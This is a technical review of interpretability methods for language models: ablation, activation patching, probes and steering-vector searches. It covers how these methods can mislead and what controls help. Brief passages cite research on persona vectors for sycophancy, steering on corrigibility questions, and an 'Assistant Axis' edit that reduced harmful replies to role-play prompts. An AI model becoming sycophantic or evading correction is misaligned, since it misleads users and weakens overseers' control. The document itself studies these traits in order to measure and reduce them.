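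Choosing between counterfactual and mean values can change the result much more. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that contributed most to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual values, which come from a prompt with a different answer, and by 6.2 with means. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than a point with either replacement, so the neurons looked specialized under both methods, but their estimated contribution depended on the replacement. The drop may be larger with counterfactual values because they push the model towards the other prompt's answer.

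These comparisons concern heads and neurons, and there is little such evidence for single directions in the residual stream. A researcher can still compare the average component along a direction with its spread. If the average is much smaller than the spread, zero and mean ablation will have nearly the same effect. If it is much larger, the model rarely or never produces a value of zero, so a large effect from zero ablation needs to be checked against the effect of mean ablation.

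A coding error can matter more than any of these choices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to code "zero out this head" that acts after the model has mixed the heads, so it removes a slice of the mixture instead of the head. On a copying task, the effects from this version had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. With the correct version, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on two separate datasets.

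### Removing directions that overlap

Removing several directions causes a further problem when they are not perpendicular. Take the activation h = (1, 1) and the unit vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Removing v₁ leaves (0, 1), whose component along v₂ is 0.8. Removing that component gives

(0, 1) − 0.8(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, 0.36)

The component along v₁ was zero after the first step and is now −0.48. The result also depends on the order of the subtractions and on whether the researcher measures both components before subtracting either.

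| Procedure | Result | Component along v₁ | Component along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove v₁, then v₂ | (−0.48, 0.36) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove v₂, then v₁ | (0, −0.12) | 0 | −0.10 |
| Measure both, then subtract both | (−0.84, −0.12) | −0.84 | −0.60 |
| Remove the span | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing two overlapping directions one after the other can leave enough of a concept for later layers to use, which hides its importance. Subtracting both at once counts the overlap twice and pushes the activation past zero, which steers the model against the concept. With ten identical vectors, this would turn a component of 1 into −9. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting damage for evidence that the concept matters. The top-ten J-lens ablation involves many overlapping vectors, so its results may depend on how they are removed.

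The fix is to put the vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute h − VV⁺h, where V⁺ is again the pseudoinverse. The components along the listed vectors should then all be zero, which one line of code can check. But deleting the span can remove too much. If v₂ were (0.99, 0.14), almost the same as v₁, the two would still span the whole plane. The small difference between them might be estimation error, but deleting the span would remove everything along the direction of that difference.

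### A patch that switches on an unused pathway

The errors so far come from a bad replacement value or a bad subtraction. An edit can also mislead because of the direction itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching along a single direction v, which gives one run (the base) the component along v from another run (the source):

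h′ = h(base) + (h(source)·v − h(base)·v)v

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, but any other value would change the output. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0).

Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 does change the output. The source's component along v is 0.71 and the base's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to the base and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes as if the model had detected the concept. The direction v correlates with the concept because of the first coordinate and affects the output because of the second, though the model normally uses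 neither.

Ablation along v has the same flaw. Removing v from (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5), and removing it from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the unused second coordinate becomes active both times. Setting the component along v to another constant doesn't help, because no single constant returns the second coordinate to 0 for both kinds of prompt. Even optimal ablation, which finds the best replacement for a given direction, would therefore give this direction a positive score, so its score doesn't show whether a direction was worth testing.

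### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the sentences about Mary and John. GPT-2 small tracks which name came first and uses that to choose its answer. They searched for the relevant direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching best produces the intended change in output. They searched both the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task.

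The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on anything later, and Makelov and colleagues call these causally disconnected. Every dimension of the residual stream affects something later, so there they used the part that does not affect three important attention heads.

The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts on which the answer flipped.

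| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward block, the direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching everything had none of the intended effect, as in the two-coordinate example. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed in a block that has learned nothing.

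They found a more pronounced version in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found directions in the feed-forward blocks that made the model give the other fact's answer. Removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block did very little. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

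These results could also mean that the model has two real pathways that always cancel, and that the patch separates them. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), the opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this reading out, but they find it unlikely. The random-weights result suggests that such pairs will turn up in almost any feed-forward block between two parts that exchange information, and it would be strange if all those blocks took part.

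### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and several others at Stanford, including developers of DAS, disputed the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information, and they mainly object that genuine directions can fail the same test.

Wu and colleagues use Makelov's toy network as their example. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always x, and the third entry carries it, yet the direction (0, 0, 1) has a large disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1, the output was 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch, so only 20% of the effect remained.

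That figure depends on the vector's length, which is only 0.45. If the vector is rescaled to length one, the patch gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so the genuine direction keeps its whole effect. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because with a single output number only one connected direction exists and both share it. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two in this network. The objection holds to that extent, and a failed test is grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

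Wu and colleagues also question the measurements, because a patch can halve the score gap without changing the model's answer. For example, it might lower the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. By their standards, a search has failed if its patch flips only 4.2% of answers, and nobody would have taken that patch for the mechanism. When they repeated the search, patches flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, much as Makelov and colleagues had found. The reply to their objection is that several parts of a model often share a task, so three parts that each close half the gap would together flip the answer.

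The criticism is stronger for the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could pass such a test without generalizing. The experiment with names avoids this flaw because its test set used different names, places and sentence templates. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

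Neither group thinks that the model relies on this block to track name order. Wu and colleagues conclude that its neurons carry hardly any of that information. Makelov and colleagues found that the disconnected part of the neurons' activations clearly separates the two orders, although it has no effect on later parts of the model. The groups also disagree about whether a careful user of DAS would have mistaken the direction for a real mechanism. The answer depends mostly on the metric, and the change in score gap, which was misleading here, is also a common measure in ablation studies.

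### How often real edits do this

Simpler methods can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed an example using the difference in means between two classes. Activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A later neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four activations. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's value to 0.5. The network then answers "A", but only because of this neuron, which is 0 for every real member of A.

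Grant and colleagues found that difference-in-means edits, SAE reconstructions and DAS all produced activations in language models that differed measurably from natural ones. They stress that this is often harmless, since the unnatural part may not affect later layers.

To find out when it is harmful, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches that DAS found in the altered models worked mainly through the hidden pathways when these pushed single neurons outside their normal range.

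On the pronoun task, an edited activation's distance from the nearest natural activations was worse than chance at detecting patches that worked through a planted pathway. When one such patch was compared with one that didn't use the pathway, the first was farther away only 21–46% of the time. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later neurons. They clamped each neuron to the range of values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This ranked the two kinds of patch correctly 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the figure was 39–70% in the three larger models.

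The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches, including those along the difference in means, relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions. The clamping check then flagged about 30% of its successes on a grammar task as suspicious. The true rates could be higher, because the check misses nearly all pathways that consist of unusual combinations. All these edits were also made to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer problems than among feed-forward neurons.

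### Errors that hide a direction and errors that promote one

| Error | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value misleads later layers | Too high | Compare zero, mean and optimal replacement |
| A constant preserves content that all the prompts share | Too low | Add zero ablation, or average over more varied prompts |
| Overlapping directions leave a component behind | Too low | Remove the span and check that every component is zero |
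| Subtraction counts an overlap twice | Too high | Remove the span and check that every component is zero |
| The edit switches on an unused pathway | Too high | Patch the whole activation, drop the disconnected part, clamp later neurons, and test on new prompts |
| A spare copy makes up for the loss | Too low | Remove candidates jointly, or patch in an opposing value |

Like steering against one copy, patching in an opposing value can expose a spare copy because it pushes against the signal rather than only removing it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases, patching any one of several directions flips a decision, while ablating any one of them doesn't, even without self-repair.

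Removing random components of matching size can reveal general damage, but it doesn't show whether a component is specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's set usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But with one common method for finding the sets, removing another task's set did nearly as much harm, with an average difference in accuracy of 0.7 percentage points. The conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, so switching between these replacements would not have revealed that these sets weren't specific to their tasks.

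Errors that make scores too low are the main threat to the claim that nothing outside a short list of directions matters, because they can hide directions that do. A misleading replacement value usually doesn't cause this kind of error. The optimal-ablation score can never exceed the zero-ablation score on the same prompts, so a direction that scores near zero under zero ablation would also do so under optimal ablation. A near-zero score is therefore stronger evidence that a direction doesn't matter when it comes from zero ablation, provided that the researcher really removed the direction and no redundant copy took over its role.

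## Do the usual search methods find the directions that matter?

A researcher can ablate only directions that a search has proposed. If the search misses the directions a model depends on, even a perfect ablation of the candidates will not reveal them. Most searches rank directions in one of four ways, and each can fail in a simple example.

Suppose an activation has four entries, and z is a property of the prompt that equals 1 or −1. The model's output is 5 times entry 3 plus 100 times entry 4.

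| Entry | Value on ordinary prompts | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or −10, unrelated to z | 0 |
| 2 | z | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2z, plus or minus 0.1 at random | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 |

On ordinary prompts, the output depends only on entry 3. The four searches choose as follows.

| Search | Ranks directions by | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | How much activations vary along them | Entry 1 |
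| Predictability | How well they predict z | Entry 2 |
| Contrast | The difference in means between the two values of z | Mostly entry 2, with some of entry 3 |
| Effect | How much a push of fixed length changes the output | Entry 4 |

Removing entry 1 or entry 2 changes nothing, and entry 4 contains nothing to remove. Removing the difference in means works because it equalizes the averages and so deletes z from entry 3 as well, but a researcher can use this method only after thinking of z.

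### Two kinds of variance

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most. It misses small signals with a large effect, such as the J-space component, which accounts for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. Two papers from 2026 rank directions by how much the model's vocabulary vectors vary along them, rather than how much activations do, so they are not direct evidence for this objection.

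The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W, whose rows are the vocabulary vectors, gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, each with a singular value σᵢ. Moving an activation one unit along vᵢ changes the vector of token scores, or logits, by a length of σᵢ. The directions with the smallest σᵢ change the logits least, so they look like the safest to ignore.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this at the last step of the model, where no later layer can repair the damage. Xu sorted the directions into twenty equal bands by singular value, replaced the activation's component in one band with its average over other texts, and measured the result in two ways. The logit distance D is the sum of the squared changes in the token scores, after subtracting any change that all tokens share.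 The prediction change K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. For small changes, K is close to

F = ½ × the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability

The consequence spectrum compares F/D for each band with F/D for random subspaces of the same size. A value of 1 means the band changes the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as random directions do.

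The two measures can disagree because D counts every token equally. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of almost 50% each after "She poured the milk into the", and 100,000 other tokens share the rest. Raising the score of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 gives D = 2 and raises the probability of "cup" to 88%. Raising half of the other scores by 0.1 and lowering the other half by 0.1 gives D = 1,000 but hardly changes the prediction.

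Xu ran the test on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. Each model read 1,024 test documents and predicted the token after the 128th. Most bands stayed within about a factor of two of random, but the bottom band's value was between 12 and 38. Changes in this band moved the scores less than random changes of equal length did in every model, yet they changed the prediction several times as much. They replaced the most likely token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

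This happens because likely tokens differ from each other along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole doesn't. The bottom band holds 5% of the directions but several times that share of the squared difference between the two leading tokens' vectors. The effect disappeared when Xu raised the softmax temperature, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. At a temperature of 8, changes along the band altered the prediction only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much as random changes did.

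Removing the bottom band does disproportionate damage, but in nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much. The median document showed almost no extra damage from removing the bottom band, and the tenth of documents with the most accounted for at least 63% of the total. A researcher who tried the ablation on a few prompts could easily miss this damage.

Two years earlier, Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, had removed this same band, 5% of directions, from the residual stream of Llama 2 models after one layer at a time. This usually raised the loss more than removing random directions, mainly because it disrupted the attention sink. Attention heads have to attend to some token even when there is no useful information to move, and most of the excess attention goes to the first token, the sink. In the 13-billion-parameter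 model, an early feed-forward block marks that token with a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the band. The sharp rise in loss disappeared when Cancedda swapped the band's contents between different texts, which leaves the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text. Removing the band from only the first token brought the rise back.

So the same band supports attention in the middle of the network and helps choose between likely tokens at the end. Cancedda's maps of the loss had shown that removals after the final layers did extra damage. Xu repeated the final-step test with Cancedda's definition of the band and random changes of matched length. Changing the band moved the logits only 0.10 to 0.29 times as far as the random changes did, but it changed the prediction 3.9 to 11.2 times as much.

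These results are evidence against methods that judge a direction by how far it moves the token scores. They don't show that principal component analysis would miss the bottom band, because in the last layers before the output that band held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the activations' variance.

### Where concept directions lie

The same distinction applies to *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), which reports that concept directions concentrate in low-variance parts of the space. For each of 27 contrasts between words, such as male and female or country and capital, the researchers computed the difference in means at the final layer of 17 models. They then sorted directions by the variance of the vocabulary vectors along them. Starting from the highest-variance direction, they had to include directions with 92.6% of the total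 variance, on average, to cover half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 75.8% for random vectors.

Subtraction might create this pattern by itself, because the difference in means cancels any large component that two words share along the high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SAE features, which involve no subtraction, and with linear probes, and found the same tendency. But the evidence from probes is weak in at least one model. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe directions scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175, where a more negative score means the directions are more concentrated at the low-variance end.

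The pattern also varies between models. In the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, concept vectors were spread about as widely as random ones, and in OLMoE they lay closer to the high-variance end. In Qwen 2.5, concept vectors lay far towards the low-variance end, but grammatical information didn't lie at the high-variance end, as it did in most of the models. In six of eight models, a classifier identified parts of speech better from the top 10% of directions by variance than from the bottom 10%, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In both Qwen 2.5 models, it did better with the bottom 10%, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. The newer Qwen3 4B followed the majority on English text.

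Acharya and colleagues also steered five models with different parts of the concept vectors. In Gemma and Llama models, the high-variance part worsened the prediction of ordinary text more than the low-variance part did. In Gemma 2 2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8%, and the low-variance part by 1.8%. Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B showed no consistent difference. All the concepts were simple contrasts between words, so the results may not extend to concepts like honesty. The researchers note that variance measured over activations could show a different structure.

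### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compared the directions a probe uses with directions whose removal stops the model from doing a task. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. A linear regression on the layer 1 activations predicted the day of the year, as a position on a circle, with an R² of 0.981. Removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 42%.

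Fadnavis and colleagues then used a variant of distributed alignment search. They trained a set of directions so that removing them did as much damage as possible, whereas Makelov and colleagues had looked for the direction with the best patching effect. Removing four such directions was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Fadnavis and colleagues call the subspace spanned by these directions the mediator, and the angle between it and the probe's subspace the readout–mediator angle.

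Two subspaces with several dimensions have several angles between them. The first is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, one from each subspace. Each later angle comes from repeating the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The readout–mediator angle is the average of these angles, and it was about 88 degrees.

That is also what chance predicts. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the average squared cosine of these angles is k/d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so with k = 2,

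cos θ ≈ √(2/2,304) ≈ 0.029, and θ ≈ 88.3 degrees

With k = 4, the same formula gives 87.6 degrees, and the measured angle was 87.9. Almost any two small subspaces would be nearly perpendicular, so this angle is not evidence that the model specifically separates these two. Knowing where the date is readable did not help locate the mediator.

One reason is that the best linear predictor of a property depends on how activations vary and correlate with it, while the directions that do the most damage depend on how later layers respond. In the four-entry example, a probe selects entry 2 because it is the cleanest copy of z, although nothing uses it. A probe can even succeed before a model is trained. In an untrained Pythia model, a probe could predict the day of the year with an R² of 0.956.

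Fadnavis and colleagues compared several other ways of choosing directions at the same layer.

| Directions removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.04 |
| The date probe's | 0.6 |
| Four from iterative null-space projection | 0.0 |
| Four from LEACE | −1.0 (a rise) |
| Four from the gradients of the loss | 5.0 |
| Fifty SAE features most correlated with the date | 11.5 |
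| The four with the greatest variance | 18.5 |
| Four trained to do the most damage | 42.0 |

The variance search did better than the methods designed to find or erase the date, but its four directions were on average 86.7 degrees from the mediator, which is also close to the angle expected by chance. An angle near 88 degrees therefore doesn't show that an ablation will be harmless. The theorem that links a large angle to a small effect assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, and they don't. The cosine of 86.7 degrees is about 0.06, so removing a component of length 50 can still move the activation by about 3 along the mediator.

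Removing the four trained directions together also did 59 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Testing them separately would have made them look unimportant, as expected under the undercounting view.

Whether these directions carry the date calculation is less certain. The subspace was trained to do as much damage as possible, so some damage was guaranteed, and after the ablation the model no longer began its answers with a whole number. The closest SAE features at that layer respond to forms of the verb "to be", so the ablation may have disrupted the model's recognition of the question rather than its arithmetic. The ablation didn't break the model in general, though. Accuracy was unchanged on 160 simple addition and counting prompts and fell by 10 points on 80 subtraction-like prompts.

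The dissociation appeared on date questions in four Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers tried two other tasks only in Gemma 2 2B and describe that evidence as preliminary.

| Task | Angle | Fall after removing the probe's directions | Fall after removing the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between dates | 87.9° | 0.6 | 42 |
| Movement along a number line | 88.4° | −6 (a rise) | 20 |
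| Single-digit addition | 88.1° | 0 | 68 |

All three tasks have short numerical answers, so they don't show that probes for traits such as politeness would fail in the same way. In *Aggregate and Conquer*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) chose directions for how well they predict concepts, combined them across layers, and successfully steered models with them. A direction chosen for prediction can therefore affect the output, although steering alone doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

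### Properties that nobody thought to compare

Contrasts and probes start from a property that the researcher has named. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes such searches as "often confirmatory", since people find an honesty vector only because they went looking for one. Ablating the directions found this way can't reveal properties that the researcher hasn't named, however many directions are tested.

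A contrast also misses whatever its two sets of prompts share. If both consist of English questions, the difference in means cancels the directions that represent English or mark the text as a question, no matter how much they affect the model's output. Even for properties that differ between the sets, the average difference may not suit every prompt, as the example with emails and text messages showed.

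### Searching by effect

A researcher can avoid naming a property by looking for any direction that changes the model's later processing. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ at an early layer, typically the eighth, and train it to maximize

Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zₜ(θ) is the activation at token position t in a much later layer, and Zₜ(0) is its undisturbed value. The length R is fixed. When R was too small, nothing happened, and when it was too large, the model wrote gibberish. In most examples, an intermediate length produced fluent text with different behaviour. Random vectors of that length usually changed only the wording, if anything. The search for further vectors is restricted to directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

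This can work with a single prompt, while training an SAE requires a large collection of text. That training rewards accurate reconstruction of typical activations, so the SAE may leave out directions that matter only in rare situations.

A successor that needs less compute replaces the training with a linear approximation, in which a small push v at the early layer changes the later layer by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, find the unit vectors that make Jv longest, using about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. On seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour, both this method and Mack and Turner's steered Qwen3 14B more strongly than contrast vectors did. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the method, reports that on corrigibility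 questions, both methods often stopped the model from giving a clear answer at large strengths, which the contrast vector never did.

Other searches differ in the effect they maximize. *An Exploration of the J Lens* finds the directions that move the token scores most by taking the singular vectors of the Jacobian from a layer to those scores. At the final step, this is the same as ranking by σ, and it puts the bottom band in Xu's study last. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* trains small changes to a model's weights to produce new behaviours. Only 5 of 20 such changes corresponded to an interpretable steering vector, so a search limited to single directions would have missed most of the others.

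### Directions the model uses and directions that disturb it

A search by effect can select entry 4 in the example, which is always zero but would change the output enormously if it weren't. One commenter on Mack and Turner's post objected that such vectors may show how a network can be made to work rather than how it works. The research team replied that the search doesn't aim at any particular behaviour and had found hidden behaviours that the team had deliberately trained into a model. So at least some of the vectors it finds correspond to something the model has learned.

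A later result makes it harder to treat each vector as a separate mechanism. Starting from a vector found with Mack and Turner's method, one researcher produced more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. They might all work by overlapping with a single direction u. Because the vectors are perpendicular, their squared cosines with u can add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine would be no more than about 0.035, but adding a long enough vector might still move the activation far enough along u. Alternatively, the model may write code in response to many different disturbances. Under either explanation, the model need not have 800 directions that it normally uses for coding.

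*Power Steering* includes a more direct check of whether the model itself writes along a direction found by search. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B got only about 6% of a set of short algebra problems right, because it guessed instead of working through the steps. Steering along one direction raised this to 90%. Without steering, the model's feed-forward output on similar problems extended 3.68 times as far along that direction as along random ones, but only 0.60 times as far on word problems without mathematics. So the model writes along this direction when it processes arithmetic. The search, which ranked directions by effect alone, had put a different direction first. That direction didn't help with the problems, and the model's output extended only 0.34 times as far along it as along random ones.

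A better ranking combines how much activations vary along a direction with how strongly the output responds to it. In the four-entry example, multiplying each entry's variance by its squared weight gives 0, 0, 1.25 and 0, which identifies entry 3. Xu used a similar product to decide which 20% of the unembedding's directions to remove. Compared with removing random directions, removing those with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), while removing those with the smallest product raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less. In most models, combining the activations' variance with logit distance did even better. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from taking the activations into account.

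The product is reliable at the final step because no later layer can compensate. Earlier in the network, it can miss spare copies of a fact. If two directions each carry a full copy, a small push along either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Fadnavis and colleagues trained several directions to do the most damage together. This method could find both copies, but researchers would still need to check that the damage came from losing the fact.

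## Can style be separated from general computation?

Some directions change only how a model writes. If researchers could identify these reliably, they could set them aside, leaving a shorter, easier-to-check list of the directions a model needs for solving problems. But a direction that seems to affect only tone in a few tests may also be needed for recall or arithmetic, and researchers who have classified it as style have little reason to test it again.

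### Finding a direction for style

The usual method for isolating style starts with pairs of texts that have the same content in two styles, such as a complaint written as a formal letter and as a text message. Subtracting one style's average activations from the other's cancels the shared content, so the difference should be mostly style. Researchers then test this vector by steering with it on topics the pairs didn't cover. If the vector also encoded the pairs' subject, steering a recipe with it would add complaints as well as make the instructions more formal.

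The matching is rarely exact. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that vectors estimated from diverse data also pick up irrelevant features, and they use a sparse autoencoder to reduce this noise.

Kai Konen and colleagues published an early example, called style vectors, in 2024. For each style, they took Alpaca 7B's average activation on texts in that style and subtracted its average on texts in other styles. They used reviews sorted by sentiment, online comments labelled by emotion, and lines of Shakespeare with modern versions. Only the Shakespeare lines came in pairs with the same content. They then used the vectors to steer the model's answers to new questions, and scored the answers with sentiment and emotion classifiers. The results are evidence that the vectors carry over to new content,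 but they don't show whether Alpaca could still solve a problem when steered to sound angry.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for directions linked to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They find each direction, called a persona vector, by comparing replies to the same questions under instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. A persona vector can include more than style, because the replies may also differ in content, as when a sycophantic reply endorses a false claim that a frank one corrects. When the researchers steered against these vectors in models that had acquired the traits through fine-tuning, the traits weakened, but scores on MMLU fell as the steering grew stronger. Steering towards the trait during fine-tuning, which reduces the pressure to shift the model that way, lowered the scores less. Strong steering along random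 directions also lowers accuracy, so the fall in scores doesn't prove that the vectors carry general computation.

The Assistant Axis, which Christina Lu and colleagues described in 2026, runs from the average activation of a model playing other characters to its average as an ordinary assistant. They found it in three open models by having each play hundreds of roles. To keep a model in its usual role, they edited an activation only when its component along the axis fell below a normal range. This roughly halved harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to provoke them, and scores on capability benchmarks hardly changed. But on an ordinary benchmark question, the component is usually within the normal range, so the edit does little. The stable scores therefore show that the edit is safe to use, but not whether the model needs the axis.

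### Scoring both at the same strength

Neuroscientists often test whether two functions are separate by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating sets of neurons produced no double dissociation between two tasks, with a score of 0.00. Ablating subspaces raised the score to 0.37 when the subspaces had to be perpendicular, and to 0.47 when they didn't.

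To test whether style can be separated from general computation in a language model, a researcher would measure both style and task performance after every edit. A style direction should change the style more than a random direction does, without lowering task scores more than the random direction does. A general-computation direction should lower scores on many unrelated tasks, whether or not it changes the style. All the edits should move the activation by the same distance, at the same layers and token positions, and the researcher should repeat the test at several distances.

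These details matter in, for example, a hypothetical model whose activations have three entries, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The formality of its writing depends on f = h₁ + h₃, and its reasoning depends on r = h₂ + h₃. Formal texts differ from casual ones equally in h₁ and h₃ and not at all in h₂, so the difference in means points along (0.71, 0, 0.71).

| Push of length 1 along | Change in f | Change in r | Result |
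|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Style |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | General computation |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Both |
| (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 | Both |

The model has a direction for style alone, but the difference in means is not that direction. A vector's failure on the test is therefore only weak evidence that style and reasoning can't be separated.

Now suppose that answers go wrong only when r changes by more than 0.5. A push of 0.4 along (0, 0, 1) makes the writing more formal and leaves every answer correct, so the direction would seem stylistic. A researcher who compared it with a push of 1 along (0, 1, 0) would seem to find a clean double dissociation. Using a strength of 1 for both would reveal the mistake, because the push along (0, 0, 1) would then make answers wrong too.

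Testing only one task can also mislead. Pushing along (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) raises f by 1.15 but leaves r unchanged at any strength, because the changes in h₂ and h₃ cancel. The same push would damage a second task that used h₂ alone.

A test also needs enough questions for an unchanged score to rule out a real loss. With 200 questions and 92% accuracy, as in Srivastav's test of Qwen, the standard error of a score is √(0.92 × 0.08/200), or 1.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is 2.7 points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the runs question by question reduces this error.

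### Tests that the J-space ablation would pass

The choice of tasks can determine whether a set of directions appears to affect only style. Suppose someone ablated the most active J-lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 and checked only fluency, MMLU and SQuAD. The writing would become more generic but stay fluent, and both scores would barely change, so the J-space would appear to be a set of style directions. Under heavy ablation the model would also fail nearly all two-hop questions, but these tests wouldn't detect that.

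MMLU and SQuAD put the answer in the prompt, MMLU as one of the options and SQuAD as part of the passage. A model can do well on them by recognizing the answer, without keeping track of an intermediate result that it hasn't written down. The two-way test therefore needs some tasks that require tracking such results and some that require free writing.

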